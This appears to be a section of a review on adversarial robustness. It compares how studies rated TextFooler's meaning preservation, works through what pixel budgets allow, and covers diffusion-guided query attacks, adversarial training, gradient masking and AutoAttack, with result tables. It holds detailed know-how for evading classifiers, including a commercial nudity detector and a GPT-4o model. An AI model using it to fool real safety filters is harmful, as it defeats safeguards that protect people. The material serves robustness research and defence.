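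### Why the ratings differ

The studies of TextFooler used different questions and different pieces of text. To make the similarity and meaning ratings easier to compare, the table puts them on a scale from 0 (the most negative answer) to 1 (the most positive).

| Study | What the raters saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Both sentences | Whether they were similar | 0.91 and 0.86 |
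| Morris and colleagues | Both texts, with changes highlighted | Whether the changes preserved the meaning | 0.57 |
| Hauser and colleagues | The changed word in an 11-word stretch | Whether the change preserved the meaning | 0.41 |
| Jin and colleagues | One sentence at a time | Its label | Same label for 92% and 85% |
| Mozes and colleagues | One full review at a time | Its sentiment | Same sentiment for 93% |

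Asking people whether two sentences are "similar" is a lenient test, because sentences that share nine of their ten words look similar even if the tenth reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues warn that a ready-made questionnaire on Amazon's crowd-work service uses this wording, which favours synonym attacks. Asking whether the meaning is the same doesn't entirely solve the problem. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, a surprising number of workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added an explanation and an example.

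Raters' judgments can also depend on how the texts are shown. A rater comparing two long reviews may miss a bad substitution because only a few words differ. Highlighting those words makes them easy to spot, but also draws attention to changes that may not matter to the review as a whole.

The choice of raters probably contributes too. Jin and colleagues used two people who had passed a trial round, while the later studies used crowd workers paid a few cents per answer. Morris and colleagues included no check questions and later recommended them. On average, only about five of their ten raters chose the most common answer for the same pair of texts.

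Nobody asked the same raters both versions of the question about the same texts, so the effect of the wording cannot be isolated in these studies. The attacks also differed. Jin and colleagues describe a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but both critical studies used versions with a minimum of 0.5, which allows weaker synonyms.

Studies agree much more on whether altered inputs keep their labels than on whether they keep their meaning. In sentiment tests, TextFooler's examples kept their label 92% to 93% of the time, so its high success rates on reviews mostly reflect real errors by the model. The evidence that it preserves meaning is much weaker. Labels are also less likely to hold in natural language inference, where changing one word can change the correct answer.

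Newer attacks may not preserve meaning any better than older ones. LBA changed about 20% of the words in film-review sentences to fool a GPT-4o model, compared with 16.7% for TextFooler when it attacked BERT.

### What a pixel limit does and doesn't guarantee

Xu and colleagues consider label changes mainly a problem for text. Adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda is unlikely to make a person see a gibbon. Their view is reasonable for very small perturbation budgets, but a norm measures how much the pixel values change, not how the image looks or what it shows.

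If an attack raises every value in a photograph by 12 out of 255, the picture becomes slightly brighter, and few people would notice without the original beside it. If the attack instead raises the values in every other column by 12 and lowers the rest by 12, it covers the picture with stripes, even though this change has the same L∞ and L2 size as the first (ignoring values too close to 0 or 255 to move that far).

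Square Attack starts with randomly coloured stripes of this kind. At ε = 0.05, neighbouring stripes can differ by up to 25.5 steps in each colour channel, a tenth of the full range. At ε = 4/255, the difference is at most 8 steps. The squares it adds later can leave equally sharp edges, which are easiest to see in smooth areas such as sky.

Visible stripes don't normally change the correct label, since a cat behind faint coloured stripes is still a cat. The correct label could change when an attack can remove the features a person relies on or draw new ones. Brightening the darker side of an edge by ε and darkening the lighter side by ε removes a contrast of up to 2ε. Changes of the same size can also create an edge with that much contrast on a plain background.

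| Budget | Largest change to one value, out of 255 | Largest contrast it can remove or create |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4 | 8 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 25.5 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 102 |

A grey moth might differ from the grey bark behind it by 20 brightness levels out of 255. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can shift the moth and the bark by up to 4 levels each, which leaves a difference of at least 12, so the moth stays visible. A budget of 16/255 is enough to erase the moth completely, and a model that then no longer labels the image "moth" has made no mistake. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no label would be correct.

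These are limits on what an attacker could do, and an ordinary query attack isn't designed to reach them. It keeps any changes that lower the model's score, whether or not they would hide the moth from a person. In most photographs, objects stand out by far more than 32 steps, so even a budget of 16/255 should leave the content recognisable. In Debenedetti and colleagues' test on a commercial nudity detector, the content was still recognisable at 32/255.

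Targeted label-only attacks are more likely to change what an image means because they often start from a photograph of the target class. GuidedRay's first direction follows the difference between that photograph and the original, so it can trace the outline of the target object. With the ε = 0.2 allowed in its ImageNet tests, that outline could have a contrast of up to 102 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. If a person can see both the original cat and a dog in the final image, "dog" may not be a wrong answer.

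An L2 budget allows a different kind of label change, because the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in a few pixels. On a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit, an L2 budget of 3 can turn nine pixels from black to white or back, since the square root of nine is 3. If a thin bar nine pixels long is all that separates a 7 from a 1, the attack can erase it. On an ImageNet photograph, an L2 budget of 5 can fully change only 25 colour values, or about eight complete pixels, which is rarely enough to remove anything important.

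### An attack that redraws the image

Some attacks do not limit how much pixels can change and rely on an image generator to keep the result natural. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines query attacks with Stable Diffusion, a model that creates images from a text prompt by gradually removing noise.

Their method works as follows:

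1. Convert the photograph into the compressed form that Stable Diffusion uses, then run the last 5 of its 20 steps in reverse, which adds some noise.
2. Use a score-based attack, such as NES or SignHunter, to make a small change to this compressed image. The attack decodes each candidate into an ordinary picture and queries the target model.
3. Remove some of the noise, with the name of the original class as the prompt.
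4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the noise has gone.

The attack uses 60 queries for each change and up to 360 per photograph. It limits each change to the compressed image but sets no limit on the final picture.

The prompt pulls the picture back towards its original class, which works against the attacker. Chen and colleagues therefore added a version that also steers towards another class. At each step, one extra query finds the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score if the model is still right. The noise that the generator removes then becomes

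noise = n(no class) + w × [n(original) − n(no class)] + s × [n(runner-up) − n(no class)]

Here n is the generator's estimate of the noise under each prompt, w is 2.5, and s is 1.5 or 2.5. When s is 2.5, the runner-up class has the same weight as the original class. If the photograph shows one breed of dog and the runner-up is a similar breed, the generator may add features of that similar breed, and the model's new answer could be correct.

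Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this guidance can add features of the competing class. They also offer an alternative that never names another class and instead searches for a slight change to the numerical form of the original prompt. This search takes about 300 extra queries.

The table gives results for the strongest of the six search methods, averaged over 11 undefended networks. FID measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of a reference set. LPIPS uses features from a neural network to compare each altered image with its original. Lower is better for both.

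| Version | Queries per image | Accuracy left | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 | |
| Original prompt only | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 | 0.108 |
| Runner-up, s = 1.5 | 365 | 14.6% | 62.8 | 0.133 |
| Runner-up, s = 2.5 | 365 | 11.7% | 67.5 | 0.164 |
| Altered original prompt | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 | 0.111 |

FID and LPIPS both get worse as the pull towards the runner-up class grows, but neither measures whether the label has changed. A realistic picture of the wrong breed of dog could have little effect on FID, and LPIPS measures only how similar two pictures look, not whether they show the same thing.

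The paper also measures the average difference from the original, which without runner-up guidance corresponds to about 18 steps out of 255 per colour value. Square Attack at ε = 0.05 can't change any value by more than 12.75 steps. Most of the 18-step difference probably comes from passing the photograph through the generator, since even the weakest search method, which left accuracy at 79.6%, gave a difference of about 15 steps. A picture altered this way can look more natural than one covered in stripes, even though its pixels have changed more.

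Chen and colleagues judge from sample pictures that their method mostly preserves the object, its pose and the background, and changes fine textures such as a licence plate or the ground. Unlike Jin and colleagues, who asked people to label altered sentences, they did not ask people to label the altered images.

Two of their other experiments are relevant here. One is a toy example that replaces photographs with points on a plane, drawn from three overlapping groups. Steering towards the runner-up fooled the target model for all 100 starting points, compared with 10 for the same kind of attack without steering. If the target learned its boundaries well from samples of the three groups, a point that crosses a boundary is more likely to belong to the new group than to the old one, so the model's new answer is the best one available.

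The other experiment, which used real photographs, is more reassuring. At s = 1.5, steering towards the runner-up class alone left ResNet-50 85.2% accurate. If the guidance had often redrawn the object as something else, accuracy should have fallen much further. Changing the compressed image alone reduced accuracy to 20.8%, and adding the runner-up guidance lowered it to 14.2%. The altered prompt gave almost the same result, 13.9%, without steering towards another class, so most of the attack's success at this setting doesn't depend on the competing class. Chen and colleagues did not run this test at s = 2.5, where the guidance is stronger and a changed label is more likely.

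## How adversarially trained models stand up to query attacks

Unlike disturbing the scores or blocking similar queries, adversarial training can remove some of a model's adversarial examples, because it changes the labels the model gives to altered images. Developers usually train against PGD, which uses gradients that a query attacker cannot see, so a model that resists PGD should also resist weaker searches within the same perturbation budget. On ImageNet, such models mostly do. But PGD sometimes fails on models that aren't robust at all, and a query attack is a good way to detect these cases.

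### The min-max formula

Mądry and colleagues express the aim of adversarial training in one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x an image, y its correct label and δ an alteration. S is the set of alterations the perturbation budget allows, and E is the average over all images. L is the training loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker therefore tries to raise L, whereas the attacks in earlier sections try to lower the margin loss.

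Adversarial training consists of two loops. The inner loop (the "max") keeps the weights fixed and searches for the change to each image that most increases the loss. The outer loop (the "min") keeps those altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The new weights have different weaknesses, so the inner loop searches again at the next training step.

A simple classifier shows how this affects what a model learns. It multiplies each image value by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. In one photograph of a cat, one value is 0.3 above mid-grey and 100 others are each 0.01 above it. The budget is ε = 0.03.

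| Weights | Total for the photograph | Total after the worst alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the strong value, 0 for the rest | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27 |
| 1 for all 101 values | 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 | 1.30 − 101 × 0.03 = −1.73 |

Ordinary training favours the second set of weights, because it gives the correct answer with more confidence. Adversarial training favours the first, because an attacker can reverse all 100 weak clues at once. Giving up these weak clues may also explain why adversarially trained models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images, where the clues are useful.

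For this classifier, the worst alteration is to lower every value that has a positive weight by ε. For a deep network, the worst alteration can't be found directly from the weights, so the inner loop searches for it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget and took seven steps of 2/255. Each weight update therefore required seven extra gradient computations.

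The outer loop relies on Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the inner loop has found the worst alteration, changing the weights to lower the loss on that altered image also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth network and an exact inner solution. Neither assumption holds in practice, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

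### Why protection against PGD should carry over

The formula doesn't depend on how an attacker searches. If the loss is low for every alteration in S, every attack restricted to S fails, whether or not it uses gradients. In practice, PGD may miss the worst alteration, and training may not get the loss low enough.

To test how reliable PGD is, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from CIFAR-10 and five handwritten digits from MNIST. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and they expected even stronger protection against attackers without access to gradients.

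The second, more serious problem was that many adversarial examples remained. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. It did better against attackers without access to its gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples built on a separately trained copy of the model, and 86.0% on examples built on a copy without adversarial training. Both of these were transfer attacks, so they did not show how many of the remaining adversarial examples a query attack could find.

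### Success rates on ImageNet

Djilani and colleagues tested untargeted query attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models, using 5,000 images and ε = 4/255. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, and SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label, had up to 1,000 queries per image. TREMBA had up to about 4,000. It uses surrogate models to learn a compact description of useful alterations, then searches among them with the NES method. The table gives attack success rates.

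| Model | Parameters | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 million | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
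| Swin-L | 197 million | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The first three models had standard adversarial training. The other four are newer designs that combine adversarial training with extensive pretraining and heavily varied training images. Swin is a type of vision transformer, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

Training against a strong attack therefore protects against weaker ones. Models that resist AutoAttack better also resist Square Attack better, at least when the differences are large. Among the four newest models, AutoAttack's success rate varies by two percentage points and Square Attack's hardly varies. Doubling the size of these models did not clearly change Square Attack's success rate, although Square Attack had succeeded less often on the larger ResNets.

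The query attacks also miss most of the weaknesses that AutoAttack finds. Square Attack succeeds about 37% as often as AutoAttack on ResNet-50 and 33% as often on Swin-L. A developer who tested Swin-L only with Square Attack would see it fail on about one image in 12, but the true rate is at least one in four.

Part of the gap comes from the limit of 1,000 queries. Croce and Hein allowed Square Attack 5,000 queries when they tested it as one of AutoAttack's components. AutoAttack counts every success of its components, so the table can show the share of AutoAttack's successes that Square Attack would have found alone against four adversarially trained models from the same developers.

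| Model and budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under Square Attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Share found by Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 87.0% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 77% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 63.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 90.8% | 80.9% | 69.2% | 46% |
| ImageNet, L2 of 3 | 55.3% | 46.6% | 28.3% | 32% |

Even with 5,000 queries, Square Attack finds fewer than half of the known failures on ImageNet. It comes much closer to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget, probably because those images have far fewer values to search. It is clearly weak under L2 budgets, as it was on undefended models.

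### How large was the fall?

Djilani and colleagues report that adversarial training cuts Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 79.04% to 16.06%. The lower figure was measured at ε = 4/255 with 1,000 queries, but elsewhere the paper gives 79% as the result at ε = 16/255 with 2,000 queries. If that is right, the two figures come from different tests, and the drop of 63 percentage points isn't due to training alone.

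The 79% could also be a correct figure for the undefended model at 4/255. The paper reports that Square Attack succeeded against that model on more than 40% of images at this budget, so the fall is large under either reading, but its exact size is uncertain.

At ε = 4/255, TREMBA succeeded on 89.6% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 and 3.6% against an adversarially trained one. With four times as many search steps, its success rate on the adversarially trained model rose only to 5.2%.

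Larger alterations help the attacker much more than extra queries do. On the trained ResNet-50, TREMBA's success rate rose from 3.6% at 4/255 to 9.5% at 8/255 and 32.7% at 16/255. On Swin-L, it rose from 1.3% to 16.4% over the same range. Adversarial training protects mainly against alterations up to the size used in training, and the protection weakens gradually as they get larger.

Differences in budget may also explain why Zheng and colleagues report far higher success rates. In their benchmark, the label-only attacks RayS and SignFlip succeeded on more than 70% of images against adversarially trained ImageNet models, while SignFlip managed about 4% in the tests by Djilani and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues let some attacks run to tens of thousands of queries and probably allowed larger changes to each image. A success rate against an adversarially trained model is therefore hard to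 interpret without ε and the query limit.

In both studies, adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rate. In the benchmark, fewer attacks succeeded than on an undefended ResNet-50, but those that did used about as many queries. The success rate of MCG, the strongest score-based attack, fell the least and was only 10% to 15% lower than on ResNet-50. The query counts cover only successful attacks, so they don't show that adversarial examples are equally easy to find on the trained models.

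### Ensembles and robust surrogates

A model that ranks as more robust under AutoAttack can be more vulnerable to black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues also tested an ensemble that combines an adversarially trained model with a normally trained one to improve accuracy on unaltered images. AutoAttack succeeded on 25.5% of images against the ensemble, slightly fewer than against any single model in the study. But BASES, which adjusts the weights of ten surrogate models based on the target's outputs, succeeded on 4.8% against the ensemble, compared with 1.3% against Swin-L and 2.8% against the much older ResNet-50.

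Djilani and colleagues suspect that the normally trained half of the ensemble is responsible. The attackers' surrogates were also normally trained, so they probably shared some of its weaknesses. The ensemble also did worse than ResNet-50 against several pure transfer attacks. All these success rates are below 5%, so the ensemble still resists most attempts, but it no longer ranks first as it does against AutoAttack.

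An attacker can also use adversarially trained models as surrogates. Many are available to download, and their gradients resemble those of other trained models more closely than a normally trained model's gradients do. The table shows how replacing BASES's normally trained surrogates with adversarially trained ones changed its success rate.

| Target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|
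| ResNet-50, normally trained | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Ensemble | 4.8% | 11.8% |

With robust surrogates, BASES was more effective than Square Attack against Swin-L, and it needed only about 20 rounds of feedback from the target, while Square Attack used up to 1,000 queries. One of the surrogates was a smaller Swin model from the same developers, which may have helped. But the gain was almost as large against ResNet-18, which has a different design and came from different developers.

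Robust surrogates raised the success rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points across all the attacks and robust targets that Djilani and colleagues tried, but lowered it by 35 points against the normally trained ResNet-50. An attacker who does not know how the target was trained could try both kinds of surrogate, since testing each transferred image takes only one query.

Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in transfer attacks. They suggest this is because normally trained models make little use of some kinds of detail, such as very gradual changes across an image, that adversarially trained models rely on heavily. An alteration built using one kind of model therefore tends to change features that the other relies on less.

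### Do flatter boundaries help the attacker?

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that one effect of adversarial training helps some label-only attacks. The training moves the decision boundary further from the image, which makes an attack harder, but it also flattens the boundary. Attacks such as HopSkipJump estimate the direction that leads straight across the boundary, and the estimate is more accurate when the boundary is flat. If the boundary were perfectly flat, that direction would be the same everywhere, and the attacker would need to estimate it only once.

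They measure the benefit of adversarial training by the "robustness gain":

η = (L2 size of the change needed on the trained network) / (L2 size of the change needed on the ordinary network)

DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed an average image change of 3.618 to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.209 to fool an ordinary one, a ratio of about 17. The ratio was generally lower for three label-only attacks on 300 ImageNet images, and it rose as the attacks used more queries. Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps less when the attacker has less information.

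This need not contradict the very low success rates of query attacks in the tests by Djilani and colleagues. The gain is a ratio, so it can be low simply because the attack performs badly on both networks, as the invented figures below illustrate. The last row uses distances close to those DeepFool found.

| Stage of a label-only attack | Change on the ordinary network | Change on the trained network | Gain |
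|---|---|---|---|
| After few queries | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| After many queries | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Nearest point on the boundary | 0.2 | 3.4 | 17 |

With an L2 budget of 5, this attack would fail on both networks after few queries, but after many it would succeed on the ordinary network and still fail on the trained one. The gain is lowest at the start, when the attacker is furthest from succeeding, so a low gain does not mean the trained network is easy to fool.

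Rahmati and colleagues found that, after the same number of queries, all three attacks needed larger changes to fool the adversarially trained network than the ordinary one. Adversarial training therefore still made the attacks harder, so the two findings do not conflict.

Their evidence that a flat boundary helps certain attacks is more convincing. GeoDA, a label-only attack that assumes a nearly flat boundary, needed changes about as large as HopSkipJump's on the ordinary network. On the trained network, it needed much smaller changes than HopSkipJump for the same number of queries. DeepFool, which treats the boundary as flat at each step, converged in a median of two steps on the trained network, compared with four on the ordinary one.

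Djilani and colleagues tested only one label-only attack, SignFlip, which flips signs at random instead of estimating the direction of the boundary. Its success rate of about 4% on ResNet-50 may therefore understate what a label-only attacker can achieve. It is unclear how much better GeoDA would do, because Rahmati and colleagues tested GeoDA on a single type of network and measured L2 changes, while SignFlip's result is for an L∞ budget.

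### When PGD fails for the wrong reason

A model can do well against PGD without being robust, because misleading or vanishing gradients (gradient masking) can keep PGD from finding its adversarial examples. Gradient masking can also undermine adversarial training. If the network's gradients become misleading during training, the inner PGD loop produces fairly harmless perturbations and the training loss falls, just as it would if the network had become robust.

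Suppose a model rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 8 before classifying the image. Red values of 121 and 121.1 both become 120, so a tiny change has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the value from 121 by 4 gives 125, which rounds to 128, while lowering it by 4 gives 117, which still rounds to 120. Changes as large as the budget allows can therefore affect the model's output.

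Square Attack switches whole blocks of pixels between the largest allowed increase and the largest allowed decrease, then checks whether the margin fell, so the zero gradient does not stop it. Query attacks that estimate gradients from small changes can fail in the same way as PGD. With the settings described earlier, NES typically changes each pixel value by about a quarter of a level on the 0–255 scale, so the rounding would hide most of its test changes.

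Query attacks are a useful check on white-box attacks such as PGD. A white-box attacker can do everything a query attacker can, so a well-designed white-box attack should succeed at least as often. If a query attack succeeds more often than PGD within the same budget, PGD has missed some adversarial examples and its result overstates the model's robustness.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues against attacks limited in L2 norm, although the model had been trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. The query attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the model's accuracy under each attack.

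| L2 budget | PGD, one run | PGD, 100 restarts | SignHunter | SimBA | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 75.8% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 58.1% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, the model classifies 69.2% of digits correctly under a single run of PGD, 36.0% under PGD with a hundred restarts, and 2.4% under a single run of Square Attack. A developer who ran PGD only once would therefore overestimate the model's robustness. The large effect of restarts is a warning sign that a single run is unreliable here. By contrast, when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD under the L∞ budget, the losses for each image were nearly the same every time.

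Mądry and colleagues tested the model with PGD and reported that it kept quite good accuracy even at an L2 budget of 4.5. But Square Attack cut accuracy to 0.6% at a budget of 3.0, and every change allowed at 3.0 is also allowed at 4.5, so the true accuracy at 4.5 cannot be higher than 0.6%. Mądry and colleagues note that changes as large as 4.5 could confuse even a person, so some of the model's errors there might be reasonable. Such errors are less likely to be reasonable at 2.5, where an attacker can turn only about six of the 784 pixels from black to white.

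The choice of query attack also affects how robust a model appears. SignHunter left the model with 94.9% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.5, so a developer who tested with only this attack would have concluded that the model was very robust. The attack fails because it has to spread its L2 budget evenly across all the pixels.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar problem with Logit Squeezing, a defence that trains a network to keep its raw scores small. On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, one run of PGD left 70.6% accuracy. PGD with 10,000 restarts lowered this to 5.0%, while a single run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries lowered it to 2.6%.

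The adversarially trained MNIST model held up within the L∞ budget of 0.3 it was trained for. The best white-box attack known at the time left it with 88.13% accuracy, and Square Attack left it with 88.25%. To get this close, Square Attack needed 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. That many queries would be acceptable for a developer testing their own model but difficult for a real attacker.

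### Why AutoAttack includes a query attack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that developers could test a model without tuning each attack by hand, because poor tuning had made many defences look stronger than they were. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. The last column of the table shows each attack's largest shortfall from the best single attack on any of 49 defended models that use no randomness.

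| Attack | How it works | Worst shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with automatic step sizes | 89 |
| APGD with the DLR loss | The same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Under 12 |
| FAB | Uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error | 59 |
| Square Attack | Random search with up to 5,000 queries | 70 |

APGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows. It judges progress at fixed checkpoints by whether at least 75% of recent steps raised the loss and whether the best result has improved. After halving the step size, it returns to the best image found so far. Step size strongly affects ordinary PGD, and APGD removes the need to choose one for each model.

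The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss deals with one common cause of gradient masking. If the correct class has a raw score of 1,000 and the others have 600 and 200, the model's probability for the correct class is so close to 1 that a computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The basic form of the DLR loss uses a ratio of raw scores instead:

DLR = −(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

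For scores of 1,000, 600 and 200, the loss is −(1,000 − 600) / (1,000 − 200) = −0.5. Dividing all the scores by 100 gives 10, 6 and 2, and the loss is still −0.5. Larger scores alone therefore don't protect a model from this attack. AutoAttack uses a version of the formula that targets a particular wrong class.

The DLR loss doesn't help when the gradients of the raw scores are misleading, which is why Croce and Hein wanted at least one attack that uses no gradients. For example, Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 defence they published in 2020. The two versions of APGD reduced this to 40.0% and 32.3%, while FAB caused no new misclassifications. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

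Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST models. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, APGD with the DLR loss was usually the strongest, and Square Attack rarely succeeded where the other three failed. So for most adversarially trained photo classifiers, Square Attack mainly helps confirm that the other three attacks are not failing because of unhelpful gradients.

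Square Attack cannot replace gradient attacks, because it also sometimes fails badly. On another CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 71.4% under Square Attack but 0.5% under APGD with the DLR loss. Square Attack also does poorly against models with randomised outputs. On one such CIFAR-10 model, it lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 78.6%, even though it averaged 20 outputs before accepting each change. APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 48.8%.

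## Whether training on query-attack examples protects against stronger attacks

Adversarial training can use examples from a query attack instead of PGD. A developer might choose this because the model processes words, which can't change by a small fraction the way pixels can, or because they expect attacks only from customers with query access. The trained model should resist that query attack, but it is less clear whether it would also resist a different query attack or PGD.

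Direct tests are scarce for images and more common for text. In most of them, training protects well against the attack that supplied the examples and somewhat against similar ones. Protection against white-box attacks ranges from none to moderate.

### What a weak search leaves out

The min-max formula uses the loss on the worst alteration within the perturbation budget, but training lowers the loss only on the alterations that the inner search finds. Suppose a classifier mislabels a photograph of a cat when it is altered with either coloured squares or a fine pattern that varies from pixel to pixel. Training on examples from Square Attack, which contain squares and stripes, could correct the errors on squares but leave those on the fine pattern, which PGD would then find.

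Query attacks also usually stop as soon as the model makes an error. A change that lowers the margin from 0.50 to −0.01 ends the search, even if another change within the budget would lower it to −0.60. In training, PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps, even after the model is wrong, so its examples tend to lie further beyond the decision boundary.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe a less obvious problem. Let x_a be the example that the attack finds and M the highest loss anywhere within the budget. The training loss L(x_a) can be low in two situations:

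robust model: L(x_a) ≈ M ≈ 0

misleading model: L(x_a) is far below M

Small changes to an input can still fool the misleading model, but the attack fails to find them. This is called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend.

They found the problem in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained against a single-step attack in earlier work. That attack computes one gradient and changes every pixel value by the full ε to push the prediction towards the class that the model considers least likely. The table shows how often the network and an ordinary copy mislabelled ImageNet photographs at ε = 16/256. Both mislabelled 22.0% of unaltered photographs.

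| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on single-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Small random step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Single-step examples built on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The trained network appears robust to the single-step attack used in training, with an error rate of 26.6%. Adding a small random step before the attack raises the error rate to 64.8%, because it moves the image out of the small region where the gradient is misleading. Even adversarial examples built on a different network fool the trained network more often than the single-step attack on its own gradients.

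Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier this way, and it was more than 90% accurate against the modified attack but 18.0% accurate against 20 steps of PGD.

These experiments used gradients, so they are only analogous to training on query attacks, and Square Attack is much harder to disrupt than a single gradient step. But whenever an attack runs against the model during training, whether or not it uses gradients, the loss can fall because the attack has become worse at finding adversarial examples. Dashed Line Defense shows that a pattern of scores can make Square Attack fail without removing any adversarial examples.

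### The cost of training on queries

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so running ten steps of PGD on each takes 500,000 forward-and-backward passes through the network per epoch (one round of training on the whole set). A query attack with 1,000 queries per image takes 50 million forward passes. Ehghaghi and colleagues use the standard estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each PGD step takes about as much compute as three queries.

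| Inner attack | Passes per image | Passes per epoch | Computation relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 forward and backward | 500,000 | 1 |
| Query attack, 1,000 queries | 1,000 forward | 50 million | 33 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 5,000 forward | 250 million | 167 |
| RayS, 10,000 queries | 10,000 forward | 500 million | 333 |

An attack that succeeds early uses fewer queries, but early successes become rarer as training makes the model more robust. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on about 16% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It would have used the full 1,000 queries on each of the other 84%.

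*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) concludes that Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries, takes too much computation to use directly in adversarial training, and that reducing the number of queries makes it much less effective. In the same paper, RayS was weaker than Square Attack even with 10,000 queries.

Published tests of image classifiers trained on Square Attack examples seem to be rare. One likely reason is the amount of computation needed to generate the examples. Another is that anyone training a network already has its gradients, so they can use PGD to generate stronger examples with much less computation.

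An option that takes less compute is to run the query attack once, store the results and reuse them in every epoch. With 1,000 queries per image, this takes 50 million forward passes, while making new PGD examples for 100 epochs takes the equivalent of 150 million. Training on stored examples also cannot produce a misleading model in the way Tramèr and colleagues describe, because changes to the model no longer affect the attack that made the examples. But stored examples are based on an earlier model's errors, so they may miss errors that a new run of the attack could find in the current model.

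### Image classifiers trained on transferred examples

For images, the closest evidence comes from training on adversarial examples built on other models. Like stored query-attack examples, these don't depend on the gradients of the model being trained. But they weren't made by a query attack, so the results only partly apply here.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed this method, ensemble adversarial training, to remedy misleading gradients. Half of the images in each training batch are single-step adversarial examples, generated in rotation from the current model and a few fixed models trained beforehand. The table shows error rates for Inception v3 on ImageNet at ε = 16/256. The last column gives the highest error rate among 20 transfer attacks, all built on networks not used in the training.

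| Training | Unaltered images | White-box single step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step examples from the model itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| The same, plus two other models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| The same, plus three other models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

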